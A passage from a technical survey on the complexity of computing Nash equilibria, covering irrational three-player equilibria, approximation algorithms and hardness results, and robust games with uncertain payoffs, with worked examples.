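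Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, refuted that as well, for payoffs between −1 and 1 and noise up to a small constant. They start from a small hard game and replace every cell with a large block of identical cells. If both players spread their probability widely within the blocks, the noise averages out and they are in effect playing the original hard game.

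The noise could by chance create a few cells with unusually high payoffs, and an equilibrium that uses only those cells would not help solve the hard game. To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a large random zero-sum game to the hard one. In a zero-sum game, a cell that is exceptionally good for one player is exceptionally bad for the other, so no small set of cells suits both, and every equilibrium must be spread over many cells. Because the reduction is randomised, it shows only that no efficient randomised algorithm exists unless every PPAD problem has one.

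### Three players and irrational equilibria

Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium. Once we know which actions each player uses, the probabilities solve a system of linear equations, and the resulting fractions have a reasonable number of digits. With three players, each player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equations are quadratic and their solutions can contain square roots.

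In a small three-player game with whole-number payoffs, each player chooses in or out, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 choose in.

- Player 1 earns 3 for in if player 2 is in, and 0 if not. For out, player 1 earns 2 if player 3 is in and 1 if not.
- Player 2 has the reverse incentives, and earns 3 for out if player 1 is in, and 0 if not. For in, player 2 earns 2 if player 3 is in and 1 if not.
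- Player 3 earns 2 for in. For out, player 3 earns 9 if both others are in, and 0 otherwise.

Player 1 prefers to be in when $3p_2 > 1 + p_3$, and player 2 prefers to be in when $1 + p_3 > 3p_1$. If player 1 were always in, player 2 would stay out, and then player 1 would prefer to be out. If player 1 were always out, player 2 would go in, and then player 1 would prefer to be in. So player 1 must mix, which requires $3p_2 = 1 + p_3$. Then $p_2$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, so player 2 also mixes and $3p_1 = 1 + p_3$.

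Player 3 then compares 2 with $9p_1p_2 = (1 + p_3)^2$. This product equals 4 if player 3 is certain to play in and 1 if player 3 is certain to play out, and in either case player 3 would gain by switching. Player 3 must therefore be indifferent, so $(1+p_3)^2 = 2$. The unique equilibrium has $p_3 = \sqrt 2 - 1$ and $p_1 = p_2 = \sqrt 2/3$.

Some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly as fractions. Finding an exact equilibrium for three or more players is therefore not a standard search problem, and it lies outside PPAD. The PPAD-completeness theorems for these games are about approximate equilibria with exponentially small error.

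Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class *FIXP* for the problem of computing exact equilibria. It consists of the problems whose solutions are fixed points of a function that a circuit computes on real numbers, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Computing an exact equilibrium in a three-player game is complete for this class, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. The third player introduces multiplication of two variables. If the circuit may multiply only by constants, its fixed points include rational ones, and the class shrinks to PPAD.

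The distinction also matters for approximate answers. A profile in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount may still be far from every exact equilibrium, and computing the digits of an exact equilibrium seems to be harder than finding such a profile. The *square-root sum* problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, is a benchmark for that kind of difficulty. Nobody has shown that it is even in NP.

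The same jump between two and three players occurs in games that unfold over time. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) covers games in which players take turns moving between states and discount later payoffs. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's strategy depends only on the current state. Finding one is in PPAD for two players, and Lemke's algorithm, a close relative of Lemke-Howson, can in principle do it. Some three-player games have only one stationary equilibrium, and it is irrational. With four players, the problem is at least as hard as square-root sum.

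*Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) gives a running time of $2^{O(n)}$ for computing exact two-player equilibria with $n$ actions per player. For three or more players, it compares methods that only approximate an equilibrium. One standard method, which solves the polynomial equations directly, takes $n^{O(n)}$ steps per digit of accuracy. In the paper's model, random noise reduces the expected number of steps to $2^{O(n)}$ per digit, which is still exponential.

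## Approximate Nash equilibria

Few players would switch strategies for a tiny gain, so one way around the hardness of exact equilibria is to allow small gains from switching. A player's *regret* is the payoff from their best response minus their actual payoff. In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, no player's regret exceeds ε, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An exact equilibrium has ε = 0, and every pair of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete if ε must shrink polynomially as the game grows, but it is much easier if ε is fixed, for example at 0.1.

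### Sampling from an equilibrium

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which both players use few actions. They proved this by taking an exact equilibrium $(x, y)$ of a game with $n$ actions per player and drawing a small sample of actions from each player's strategy.

Draw $k$ columns independently according to $y$, allowing repeats, and let $\hat y$ be the strategy that picks one of these $k$ draws uniformly. Draw $k$ rows from $x$ in the same way to get $\hat x$. The payoff of row $i$ against $\hat y$ is then an average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean $(Ay)_i$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their means, this payoff is more than ε/2 too high with probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$, and the same bound holds for too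 low. With $n$ rows, $n$ columns and two directions, the sample can go wrong in $4n$ ways, so the probability that anything goes wrong is at most $4n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is below 1 when

$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and then at least one possible sample has no such error.

That sample is an ε-approximate equilibrium. Player 1 uses only rows played in the original equilibrium, so each gives the best-response payoff $u$ against $y$. Against $\hat y$, these rows give at least $u - \varepsilon/2$ and no row gives more than $u + \varepsilon/2$, so player 1 can't gain more than ε by switching. The same argument works for player 2.

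With a million actions per player and ε = 0.1, the formula gives $k = 3{,}041$, so each player needs to use at most about 0.3% of their actions. With 1,000 actions per player it gives $k = 1{,}659$, more than the number of actions, so the bound is useless.

An algorithm can't draw the sample, because it doesn't know the equilibrium. It can, however, try every possible $\hat x$, i.e. every way of choosing $k$ rows with repeats. For each one, a linear program finds the strategy $y'$ that makes the larger of the two regrets as small as possible:

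$$\min_{y',\,h}\; h \quad\text{subject to}\quad h \ge (Ay')_i - \hat x^\top A y' \;\text{ for every row } i,\quad h \ge v - \hat x^\top B y',$$

where $y'$ is a probability distribution and $v$ is player 2's best-response payoff to $\hat x$, a constant once $\hat x$ is fixed. For at least one $\hat x$ the optimum is at most ε.

There are at most $n^k$ candidates, so the running time is $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. This is called *quasi-polynomial* because the exponent grows only logarithmically with $n$. The algorithm is impractical as it stands, since for a million actions and ε = 0.1 there are about $10^{8975}$ candidates. Its importance is theoretical, because it rules out some kinds of hardness.

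### What polynomial time can guarantee

Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou found a simple algorithm for ε = 1/2. It starts with any row, finds player 2's best response to that row, and then finds player 1's best response to that column. Player 2 plays the column, and player 1 plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. Player 1 plays a best response half the time and loses at most 1 the other half, so player 1's regret is at most 1/2. Player 2's column is a best response to the first row, which player 1 plays half the time, so player 2's regret is also at most 1/2.

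In the three-by-two game from the Lemke-Howson example, if player 1 starts from Middle, player 2's best response is Right, and player 1's best response to Right is Bottom. Mixing Middle and Bottom evenly gives player 1 a payoff of 5.5 against Right, while Bottom alone would give 6. Right is player 2's best response to the mixture, so only player 1 could gain by switching. After dividing the payoffs by 6, this is a 0.083-approximate equilibrium. Starting from Top leads to the exact equilibrium (Top, Left).

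Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below 1/2 if it only uses strategies with fewer than roughly $\log n$ actions. They fill player 1's payoff table with random zeros and ones and give player 2 one minus player 1's payoff. The two payoffs add up to 1, so one player earns at most 1/2. When the opponent uses so few actions, a large random table almost certainly gives the poorer player an action with payoff 1 against all of them, so the poorer player's regret is at least 1/2. The logarithm in the sampling bound is therefore necessary.

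Better guarantees came from optimisation. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393 in 2008. This guarantee and the later ones include an additional error that can be made arbitrarily small by running the algorithm for longer. Their algorithm treats the larger of the two regrets as a function of both strategies and reduces it step by step, solving an LP each time to choose the direction, until no direction lowers it. Such a *stationary point* can still have substantial regret, because the function isn't convex in the two strategies jointly. The dual of the last LP provides a second strategy for each player, which is a best response to the opponent's stationary strategy. The algorithm builds a few candidate profiles from these four strategies and returns the best one.

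The record stood for fifteen years, until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis reached 1/3. They added a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's stationary and dual strategies. Each of these two algorithms does no better than its guarantee on some games, so a sharper analysis could not improve either guarantee.

Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the guarantee to about 0.30954. Their algorithm keeps the descent to a stationary point but changes what happens afterwards. A best response takes only one player's payoff into account. The LP from the sampling algorithm, which fixes one player's strategy and chooses the other's to minimise the larger regret, takes both into account. The new algorithm uses it four times:

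1. Find a stationary point and the two dual strategies.
2. Fix player 1's dual strategy and solve the LP for player 2's strategy. The dual of this LP provides a new strategy for player 1.
3. Fix this new strategy and solve the LP again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the players' roles swapped.
5. Search all mixtures of each player's stationary and dual strategies for the pair with the lowest regret.
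6. Return the best of the five profiles from steps 2 to 5.

The dual strategies are useful because of an inequality that comes with them. Suppose the LP fixes $x$ and its optimum is $h$. By duality there are a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and a strategy $x'$ for player 1 such that, for every strategy $y'$ of player 2,

$$\omega\,\bigl(x'^\top A y' - x^\top A y'\bigr) + (1-\omega)\,\bigl(v - x^\top B y'\bigr) \;\ge\; h .$$

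For every strategy $y'$ of player 2, the weighted average of player 1's gain from switching to $x'$ and player 2's regret is at least $h$. Substituting strategies from the other steps for $y'$ therefore relates the five candidates to one another. A best response, by contrast, only compares one player's payoffs against one fixed opponent strategy.

The proof assumes that all five candidates have regret above some number $r$ and collects the resulting inequalities. These have a fixed number of unknowns, regardless of how many actions the game has, and they cannot all hold once $r$ exceeds about 0.30954.

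OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee. Li and Li began the project after corresponding with Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reported a guarantee $7.5 \times 10^{-45}$ below 1/3. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives a separate result for games that look the same from both players' positions.

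For three players, the best known guarantee is 1/2, which Li, Li and Deng reached in 2026 with a method called LegoNE. It uses language models to help combine steps such as "best response" and "mix" into algorithms, and a computer then bounds the worst case of each algorithm. The previous guarantee of 0.6 came from a general technique that turns a guarantee of $\alpha$ for $k$ players into one of $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $k+1$ players. Applied to the two-player guarantee of 0.30954, this technique gives only 0.59 for three players. Starting from 1/2 for three players, it gives 2/3 for four and 3/4 for five, and the guarantee approaches the trivial value of 1 as the number of players grows.

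### Why small errors probably take quasi-polynomial time

*PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) explains why finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is very unlikely to be PPAD-complete for any fixed ε > 0. A polynomial-time reduction from end of the line to this problem, combined with the sampling algorithm, would solve every PPAD problem in quasi-polynomial time, which would refute the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD.

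The best lower bound one can expect is therefore quasi-polynomial. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) summarises a proof from the year before that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)} n}$ under the PPAD hypothesis. This nearly matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. The reduction turns an end-of-the-line instance of size $m$ into a game with roughly $n = 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions per player, so $m$ is about $(\log n)^2$. If solving the instance takes $2^m$ steps, finding an approximate equilibrium of the game takes about $2^{(\log n)^2} = n^{\log n}$.

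Rubinstein proved that such an ε exists but did not give its value. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for values between that ε and 0.30954. No known result rules one out for ε = 0.01 in two-player games.

More is known about *polymatrix games*, in which each of many players plays two-player games against some of the others and receives the sum of the payoffs. Such a game can be described briefly even when its full payoff table would be enormous, so the sampling argument no longer gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues showed that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard for every ε below 0.088, even with two actions per player.

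Other games with many players are easier. In an *anonymous game*, a player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on how many opponents choose each action. With a fixed number of actions, polynomial-time algorithms exist for any fixed ε. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) shows that, with $n$ players and three actions, polynomial-time algorithms can still achieve errors that shrink like $n^{-0.99}$, but an error of $1/n$ takes quasi-polynomial time under the PPAD hypothesis.

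### Hard circuits that tolerate errors

The obvious way to turn a hard circuit with $m$ variables into a game with $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions is *birthday repetition*, which splits the variables into $\sqrt m$ groups of $\sqrt m$ each. An action names one group and a value for every variable in it. If the circuit has about $m$ constraints between pairs of variables, two random groups share about one constraint, just as a fairly small crowd usually contains two people with the same birthday. The payoffs reward players for satisfying the constraints their groups share.

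An approximate equilibrium only keeps regret small on average. A few per cent of the constraints can fail without adding much to any player's regret, so the circuit problem has to stay hard even when some gates are wrong. For NP problems, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") provides instances that stay hard despite such errors. PPAD had no counterpart, so Rubinstein had to take a much more complicated route that uses error-correcting codes.

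Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a counterpart of the PCP theorem for PPAD, and Sandholm gives a precise version. The *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture* concerns circuits that may contain cycles and whose gates add, subtract, copy, scale and compare values, like the gadgets in the PPAD-completeness proof. The conjecture is that, for some fixed tolerance and some fixed fraction, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but that fraction of the gates to within the tolerance.

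OpenAI has now proved it. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the proof is for the original formulation, which requires a *quasilinear* reduction, one that makes the instance only slightly more than proportionally larger. If the reduction had squared the size of the instance, a running-time lower bound of $2^m$ would have become $2^{\sqrt m}$, and birthday repetition would have produced nothing useful.

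Several theorems therefore no longer need to assume the conjecture. For instance, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) had shown that computing certain approximate market equilibria is PPAD-hard if the conjecture holds, and this result is now unconditional. The theorem doesn't make two-player games PPAD-hard at constant ε, since the sampling algorithm still applies, and it doesn't identify the ε at which two-player games become hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) also gives explicit limits on the allowed fraction of wrong gates, above which some versions of the circuit problem are solvable in polynomial time.

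### How the cost grows as ε shrinks

The exponent of the sampling algorithm's running time is $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026), working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, showed that this growth is essentially unavoidable, assuming both PCP for PPAD and the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. Under these assumptions, when ε tends to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, no algorithm runs in time $n^{((\log n)/\varepsilon^2)^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI has since proved PCP for PPAD, so the result now depends only on the hypothesis.

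Ordinary birthday repetition gives an exponent of only $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. If each player's groups have $k$ variables, two groups share about $k^2/m$ constraints. When the groups are small, this number is well below one. All incentives shrink by that factor, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least as small. The smallest usable $k$ is therefore about $\sqrt{\varepsilon m}$. The game has about $n = 2^k$ actions, so $m$ is about $(\log n)^2/\varepsilon$.

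Golowich solved this by making the groups unequal. Player 2 gets groups of $t$ variables and player 1 gets much larger groups of about $m/t$, so that any two groups still share a constant number of constraints. Player 1 gets only roughly $2^t$ carefully chosen assignments, because allowing every assignment of values to a large group would take $2^{m/t}$ actions, far too many. Mixtures of the chosen assignments can represent every assignment scaled down by a factor of order $t/\sqrt m$. The incentives shrink by the same factor, so ε can be as large as about $t/\sqrt m$. Since $\log n$ is about $t$, $m$ is about $(\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2$, as the sampling bound requires.

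### Hardness for every ε below 1

In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Xiaotie Deng, Ningyuan Li, Zihe Wang and Jie Zhang prove that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players $C$ for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time, assuming the PPAD hypothesis for deterministic algorithms. $C$ has to grow as ε approaches 1, because a polynomial-time algorithm finds a $(1 - 1/k)$-approximate equilibrium in any $k$-player game. For ε = 0.9, the hard games must have at least eleven players.

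The proof turns a two-player game that is hard to solve to within some small error into a game with $C$ players. Each player submits a list of $t$ action pairs from the original game, one pair per round. In each round, a filter scores every pair by how well its two actions do against the current distribution of pairs, then reduces the weight of low-scoring lists until the total weight has fallen to a fixed fraction $q$ of what it was. A player earns 1 if their list keeps its full weight through every round, and 0 otherwise.

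The average payoff is at most $q^t$, which is close to zero when there are many rounds. Suppose that no round's distribution of pairs is close to an equilibrium of the original game. Then every round's distribution puts substantial weight on pairs that score clearly below the best, and the filter removes only part of that weight. A list of each round's best-scoring pair therefore almost always survives, and any player could earn nearly 1 by submitting it. Since the players earn almost nothing on average, their average regret is close to 1, which is impossible in an ε-approximate equilibrium. So in every ε-approximate equilibrium, some round's distribution must yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game, and one can compute it quickly. The argument needs many players so that the random draws of their lists average out. The new payoff table still stays polynomial in size because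 $C$ doesn't depend on the number of actions.

### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

The sampling algorithm can also look for a *good* approximate equilibrium. If the sample comes from the exact equilibrium with the highest total payoff, each player's payoff changes by at most ε/2, and the linear program can maximise the total payoff while keeping both regrets at or below ε. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) proved in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* that no algorithm can do this much faster if the original hypothesis about 3-SAT holds. Their proof can start from an NP-hard problem because nobody knows a quick way to check that an equilibrium is the best one, so Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument against NP-hardness doesn't apply.

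OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT disproved that premise. This threatens the bound less than it might seem to. Braverman and colleagues' reduction implies that a polynomial-time algorithm for good approximate equilibria would solve formulas of size $m$ in time $2^{\sqrt m}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. OpenAI's algorithm is much slower, since its exponent is smaller than $m$ by less than a factor of $\sqrt{\log m}$.

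Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{m^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c > 0$, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds still hold under this assumption, with a slightly smaller exponent. The same calculation as in Rubinstein's theorem would still rule out finding good approximate equilibria in time $n^{(\log n)^{1-c}}$ for every fixed $c > 0$, and so in polynomial time.

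The lower bounds for ordinary approximate equilibria depend on the PPAD hypothesis, which would still hold if somebody found a saving of this size for end of the line. Rubinstein's bound would not change either, because the $o(1)$ in its exponent already absorbs logarithmic factors. However, an algorithm that solved end of the line in time $2^{m^{0.9}}$ would refute the PPAD hypothesis, and the bounds of Rubinstein, Golowich, and Deng and colleagues would then rest on a false assumption.

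## Games whose payoffs are known only within a set

An approximate equilibrium allows small mistakes, but it is still defined for players who know the payoff table. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas dropped that requirement in their 2006 paper *Robust Game Theory*. In their model, player 1 knows only that their payoff matrix lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and player 2 knows only that theirs lies in a set $\mathcal V$. Both players know both sets, and each knows that the other prepares for the worst case. A *robust-optimization equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are robust best responses to each other. As in a Nash equilibrium, each player forecasts the opponent's strategy correctly, so the players are uncertain only about the payoffs.

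The older model of uncertain payoffs is the *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Its players share a probability distribution over the possible payoff tables, and each maximises their expected payoff. If nobody has private information, the game is no harder to solve than an ordinary one. Expected payoffs are linear in the table's entries, so one can replace each entry by its mean and solve an ordinary game of the same size. Robust players have no distribution from which to compute these means. Aghassi and Bertsimas also cover players who privately learn something about their payoffs before choosing, but the computational difficulties arise even without private information.

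The *ex post equilibrium* also needs no distribution. It is a pair of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium for every possible payoff table. Economists first used it to study auctions (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020, *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*). The condition is very demanding, and many games have no such equilibrium. For example, if one action is best only in rain and another is best only in sunshine, the player may have no strategy that is best in both. Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium, because if $x$ does at least as well as $x'$ against $y$ for each possible table, then the worst result of $x$ is at least as good as the worst result of $x'$.

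Aghassi and Bertsimas prove that a finite game with bounded uncertainty sets always has a robust-optimization equilibrium. The worst-case payoff is concave in $x$, so the robust best responses to a given $y$ form a convex set. Because the uncertainty set is bounded, the worst-case payoff is also continuous in $x$ and $y$, so a limit of best responses is still a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a pair of mutual best responses, as it does in one of Nash's proofs. *A note on robust Nash equilibria with uncertainties* (Perchet, 2014) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for existence in a wider family of models, some of which also include uncertainty about the opponent's behaviour. None of these arguments provides an algorithm for finding an equilibrium.

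### Separate intervals for each payoff

Suppose player 1 knows only that each payoff $a_{ij}$ lies in some interval, and the entries can vary independently. Because probabilities are never negative, the expected payoff $x^\top A' y$ over possible payoff matrices $A'$ is smallest when every entry is at the lower end of its interval, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. If both players' payoffs are uncertain in this way, replacing them with their lower ends gives a game whose Nash equilibria are exactly the robust-optimization equilibria of the original game.

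The new game is the same size as the original, and Lemke-Howson works on it without changes. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players, since ordinary games are the special case with zero-width intervals. However, the replacement can destroy the zero-sum property. Player 1's worst case uses the low entries of $A$ and player 2's uses the high ones, so the two worst-case matrices no longer sum to zero, and zero-sum games with uncertain payoffs need separate treatment.

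The reduction sometimes works even when payoffs are linked. In the *inspection game*, one of Aghassi and Bertsimas's examples, an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or doesn't. The employer pays a wage of 15 unless an inspection catches the employee shirking. Effort costs the employee 9 and inspecting costs the employer 5, the values Loizou (2015) uses in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*. In the Nash equilibrium the employer inspects with probability 9/15 = 0.6, which leaves the employee indifferent, and the employee shirks with probability 5/15 = 1/3.

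Effort may now cost anything from 6 to 12, and an inspection anything from 4 to 6. The cost of effort appears in two cells of the table, which change together. But the highest cost is worst for every strategy the employee could choose, so the players can put 12 and 6 into the table and solve an ordinary game. The employer now inspects with probability 0.8 and the employee shirks with probability 0.4. Each player's uncertainty changes the other player's strategy. An employee who fears that effort will be costly is more tempted to shirk, and only more frequent inspections offset that.

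### Two vendors and the weather

The reduction fails when different strategies have different worst cases. Suppose two vendors each stock either umbrellas or ice cream for the season. Umbrellas sell only in the rain and ice cream only in the sun. The vendors know only that the share of rainy days, $w$, lies between 0 and 1. One vendor's payoffs are given below, and the rival's have the same form.

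| | Rival has umbrellas | Rival has ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrellas** | $w$ | $3w$ |
| **Ice cream** | $2(1-w)$ | $1-w$ |

The lower end of each entry is 0, so replacing the entries by their lower ends gives a table of zeros. Every pair of strategies is an equilibrium in that table, including the one where both vendors stock umbrellas. But in the real game, a vendor who stocks umbrellas with probability 2/3 against an umbrella seller guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3 instead of 0. The table of zeros leaves out the fact that the weather cannot be both rainy all season and sunny all season.

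Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the vendor and the rival stock umbrellas. The vendor's expected payoff is $w\,p(3-2q) + (1-w)(1-p)(1+q)$, and its minimum over $w$ is the smaller of $p(3-2q)$ and $(1-p)(1+q)$. The vendor does best by making these two equal, which gives

$$p = \frac{1+q}{4-q}.$$

The rival's condition is the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Subtracting one condition from the other gives $p = q$, so $p^2 - 3p + 1 = 0$ and $p = (3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.38$. This is the only equilibrium, and it guarantees each vendor about 0.85.

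If the vendors knew that $w = 1/2$, the game would have three Nash equilibria. In two of them one vendor stocks umbrellas and the other ice cream, and in the third both stock umbrellas with probability 2/3. All these probabilities are rational, as expected in a two-player game with rational payoffs. The robust game also has two players, with two actions each and whole-number coefficients, but its only equilibrium is irrational. Therefore, no general method can convert robust games into ordinary two-player games with rational payoffs and then recover the robust strategies by taking rational averages.

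### The multilinear system

For a general polytope, Aghassi and Bertsimas characterise the equilibria by a system of equations and inequalities. One can derive a version of it for two players from LP duality. Write $\mathcal U = \{a : Ga \ge h\}$, where $a$ lists all $mn$ payoffs of player 1. For fixed $x$ and $y$, the adversary minimises $\sum_{i,j} x_i y_j a_{ij}$ over this set. Replacing the minimum by its dual turns player 1's robust best response into an LP:

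$$\max_{x,\,w}\; h^\top w \quad\text{subject to}\quad (G^\top w)_{ij} = x_i y_j,\;\; w \ge 0,\;\; x \ge 0,\;\; \textstyle\sum_i x_i = 1 .$$

The dual of this LP is to minimise a number $v$ subject to $Ga \ge h$ and $\sum_j a_{ij} y_j \le v$ for every row $i$. It is the problem of an adversary who picks a single payoff table so as to make player 1's best response to $y$ as poor as possible. By strong duality, solutions of the two LPs are optimal exactly when their values agree. So $x$ is a robust best response to $y$ exactly when some $a$, $w$ and $v$ satisfy

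$$Ga \ge h,\quad \sum_j a_{ij} y_j \le v,\quad (G^\top w)_{ij} = x_i y_j,\quad w \ge 0,\quad h^\top w = v .$$

Adding the same conditions for player 2 gives a system whose solutions are the robust-optimization equilibria, once the auxiliary unknowns are dropped. The system is *multilinear*, meaning that every term is a number, an unknown or a product of different unknowns. With more players, the products have more factors.

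The Nash system for a 10 × 10 game has 22 unknowns, namely 20 probabilities and two best-response payoffs. If 200 inequalities describe each player's uncertainty set, the robust system adds 100 payoffs and 200 multipliers per player, for a total of 622 unknowns. This growth is manageable, given that such a set can have $2^{100}$ corners. More importantly, the payoffs $a_{ij}$ are now unknowns that multiply the probabilities $y_j$.

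One can also model the worst case by giving each of the two real players an opponent, "nature", who picks that player's payoff table to minimize the player's payoff. The robust-optimization equilibria are the real players' strategies in the Nash equilibria of this four-player game. The irrational numbers arise because player 1's payoff depends on the choices of player 1, player 2 and nature, so the equilibrium conditions contain products of unknown probabilities, as in ordinary three-player games. If the uncertainty sets have few corners, one can write out the four-player game's table, and finding an equilibrium with a small regret is in PPAD.

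To solve the system, Aghassi and Bertsimas turn it into a minimisation problem. A penalty function measures how badly a candidate violates the conditions, and a Newton-type method reduces the penalty. They found approximate equilibria of small example games this way. Loizou implemented three descent methods for the same task, including steepest descent and versions of Newton's method. All such methods can stop at a stationary point that isn't an equilibrium, and the user then has to start again from another point. Unlike Lemke-Howson, they have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

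### When each column has its own uncertainty

Perchet (2020), in *Finding Robust Nash equilibria*, identifies a class of games in which the products disappear. The condition concerns the set of payoff vectors that player 1 considers possible against $y$. This set has to be the average, with weights $y_j$, of the sets for the individual columns. It is when the columns of the payoff matrix vary independently, even if payoffs within a column are linked. Write $\mathcal U_j$ for the polytope of possible values of column $j$. The worst-case payoff is then

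$$\sum_j y_j\, g_j(x), \qquad g_j(x) = \min_{u \in\, \mathcal U_j} x^\top u ,$$

which is concave in $x$ but linear in $y$.

In the vendors' game, this means that one season applies if the rival brings umbrellas and another, unrelated season applies if the rival brings ice cream. The guarantee is now $q \min\{p,\, 2(1-p)\} + (1-q)\min\{3p,\, 1-p\}$. The first minimum peaks at $p = 2/3$ and the second at $p = 1/4$. Between these points the guarantee is linear with slope $2q - 1$, so the vendor chooses $p = 1/4$ if $q < 1/2$ and $p = 2/3$ if $q > 1/2$. If $q = 1/2$, every $p$ from 1/4 to 2/3 is equally good.

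Only two mixed strategies now matter, so one can treat each as an action in an ordinary game. The entries are the guaranteed payoffs.

| | Rival plays 1/4 | Rival plays 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Play 1/4** | 5/8, 5/8 | 5/12, 5/12 |
| **Play 2/3** | 5/12, 5/12 | 5/9, 5/9 |

The table has three Nash equilibria, in which both vendors play 1/4, both play 2/3, or both mix the two so that each stocks umbrellas with probability 1/2 overall. These are the only robust equilibria of the game with separate seasons, and their probabilities are rational numbers.

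Perchet (2018), in *Nash equilibria with partial monitoring; Computation and Lemke-Howson algorithm*, proves that this construction works whenever the linear condition holds. The functions $g_j$ divide player 1's strategies into finitely many polytopes, on each of which every $g_j$ is linear. For every $y$, some corner of one of these polytopes maximizes the worst-case payoff, and every best response is a mixture of such corners. So the corners can serve as the actions of an ordinary game.

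The catch is the number of corners, which can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Perchet's later paper avoids this with a *lifting*, which adds dimensions to the strategy space so that a robust linear program becomes an ordinary one. LP duality shows how this can work. With $\mathcal U_j = \{u : G_j u \ge h_j\}$, the multipliers $w_j$ for column $j$ become part of player 1's strategy. Player 1 then maximises $\sum_j y_j\, h_j^\top w_j$ subject to $G_j^\top w_j = x$. The matching dual conditions are

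$$G_j u_j \ge y_j h_j, \qquad \sum_j u_j \le v\,\mathbf 1 ,$$

where $u_j$ is the worst payoff vector for column $j$, already multiplied by $y_j$. Both conditions are linear in all the unknowns. With the usual either-or pairs, and the same conditions for player 2, the result is a linear complementarity problem of polynomial size.

Multiplying by $y_j$ does not work when the columns are linked. For example, if the same rainy season affects both of the rival's options, the payoffs in one column restrict the payoffs in the other. Expressing that restriction in terms of the $u_j$ requires dividing them by the unknown probabilities $y_j$, which makes the system nonlinear.

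Perchet's theorem reduces the robust problem in polynomial time to an ordinary Nash problem on a different game. For two players, this places the robust problem in PPAD. Ordinary games satisfy the theorem's condition trivially, so the robust problem is PPAD-complete, like the ordinary two-player Nash problem, although this kind of uncertainty can change the equilibria.

### Lemke-Howson with mixed strategies as labels

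Without the linear condition, using an ordinary payoff table for the corners may lead to wrong answers, but a version of Lemke-Howson can still work. Perchet's earlier paper develops the geometry for games with *partial monitoring*, in which the players know the payoffs but see only a message about the opponent's action. A player who can't distinguish two of the opponent's strategies prepares for the worse one.

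A corrected version of one of Perchet's examples shows what happens.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |

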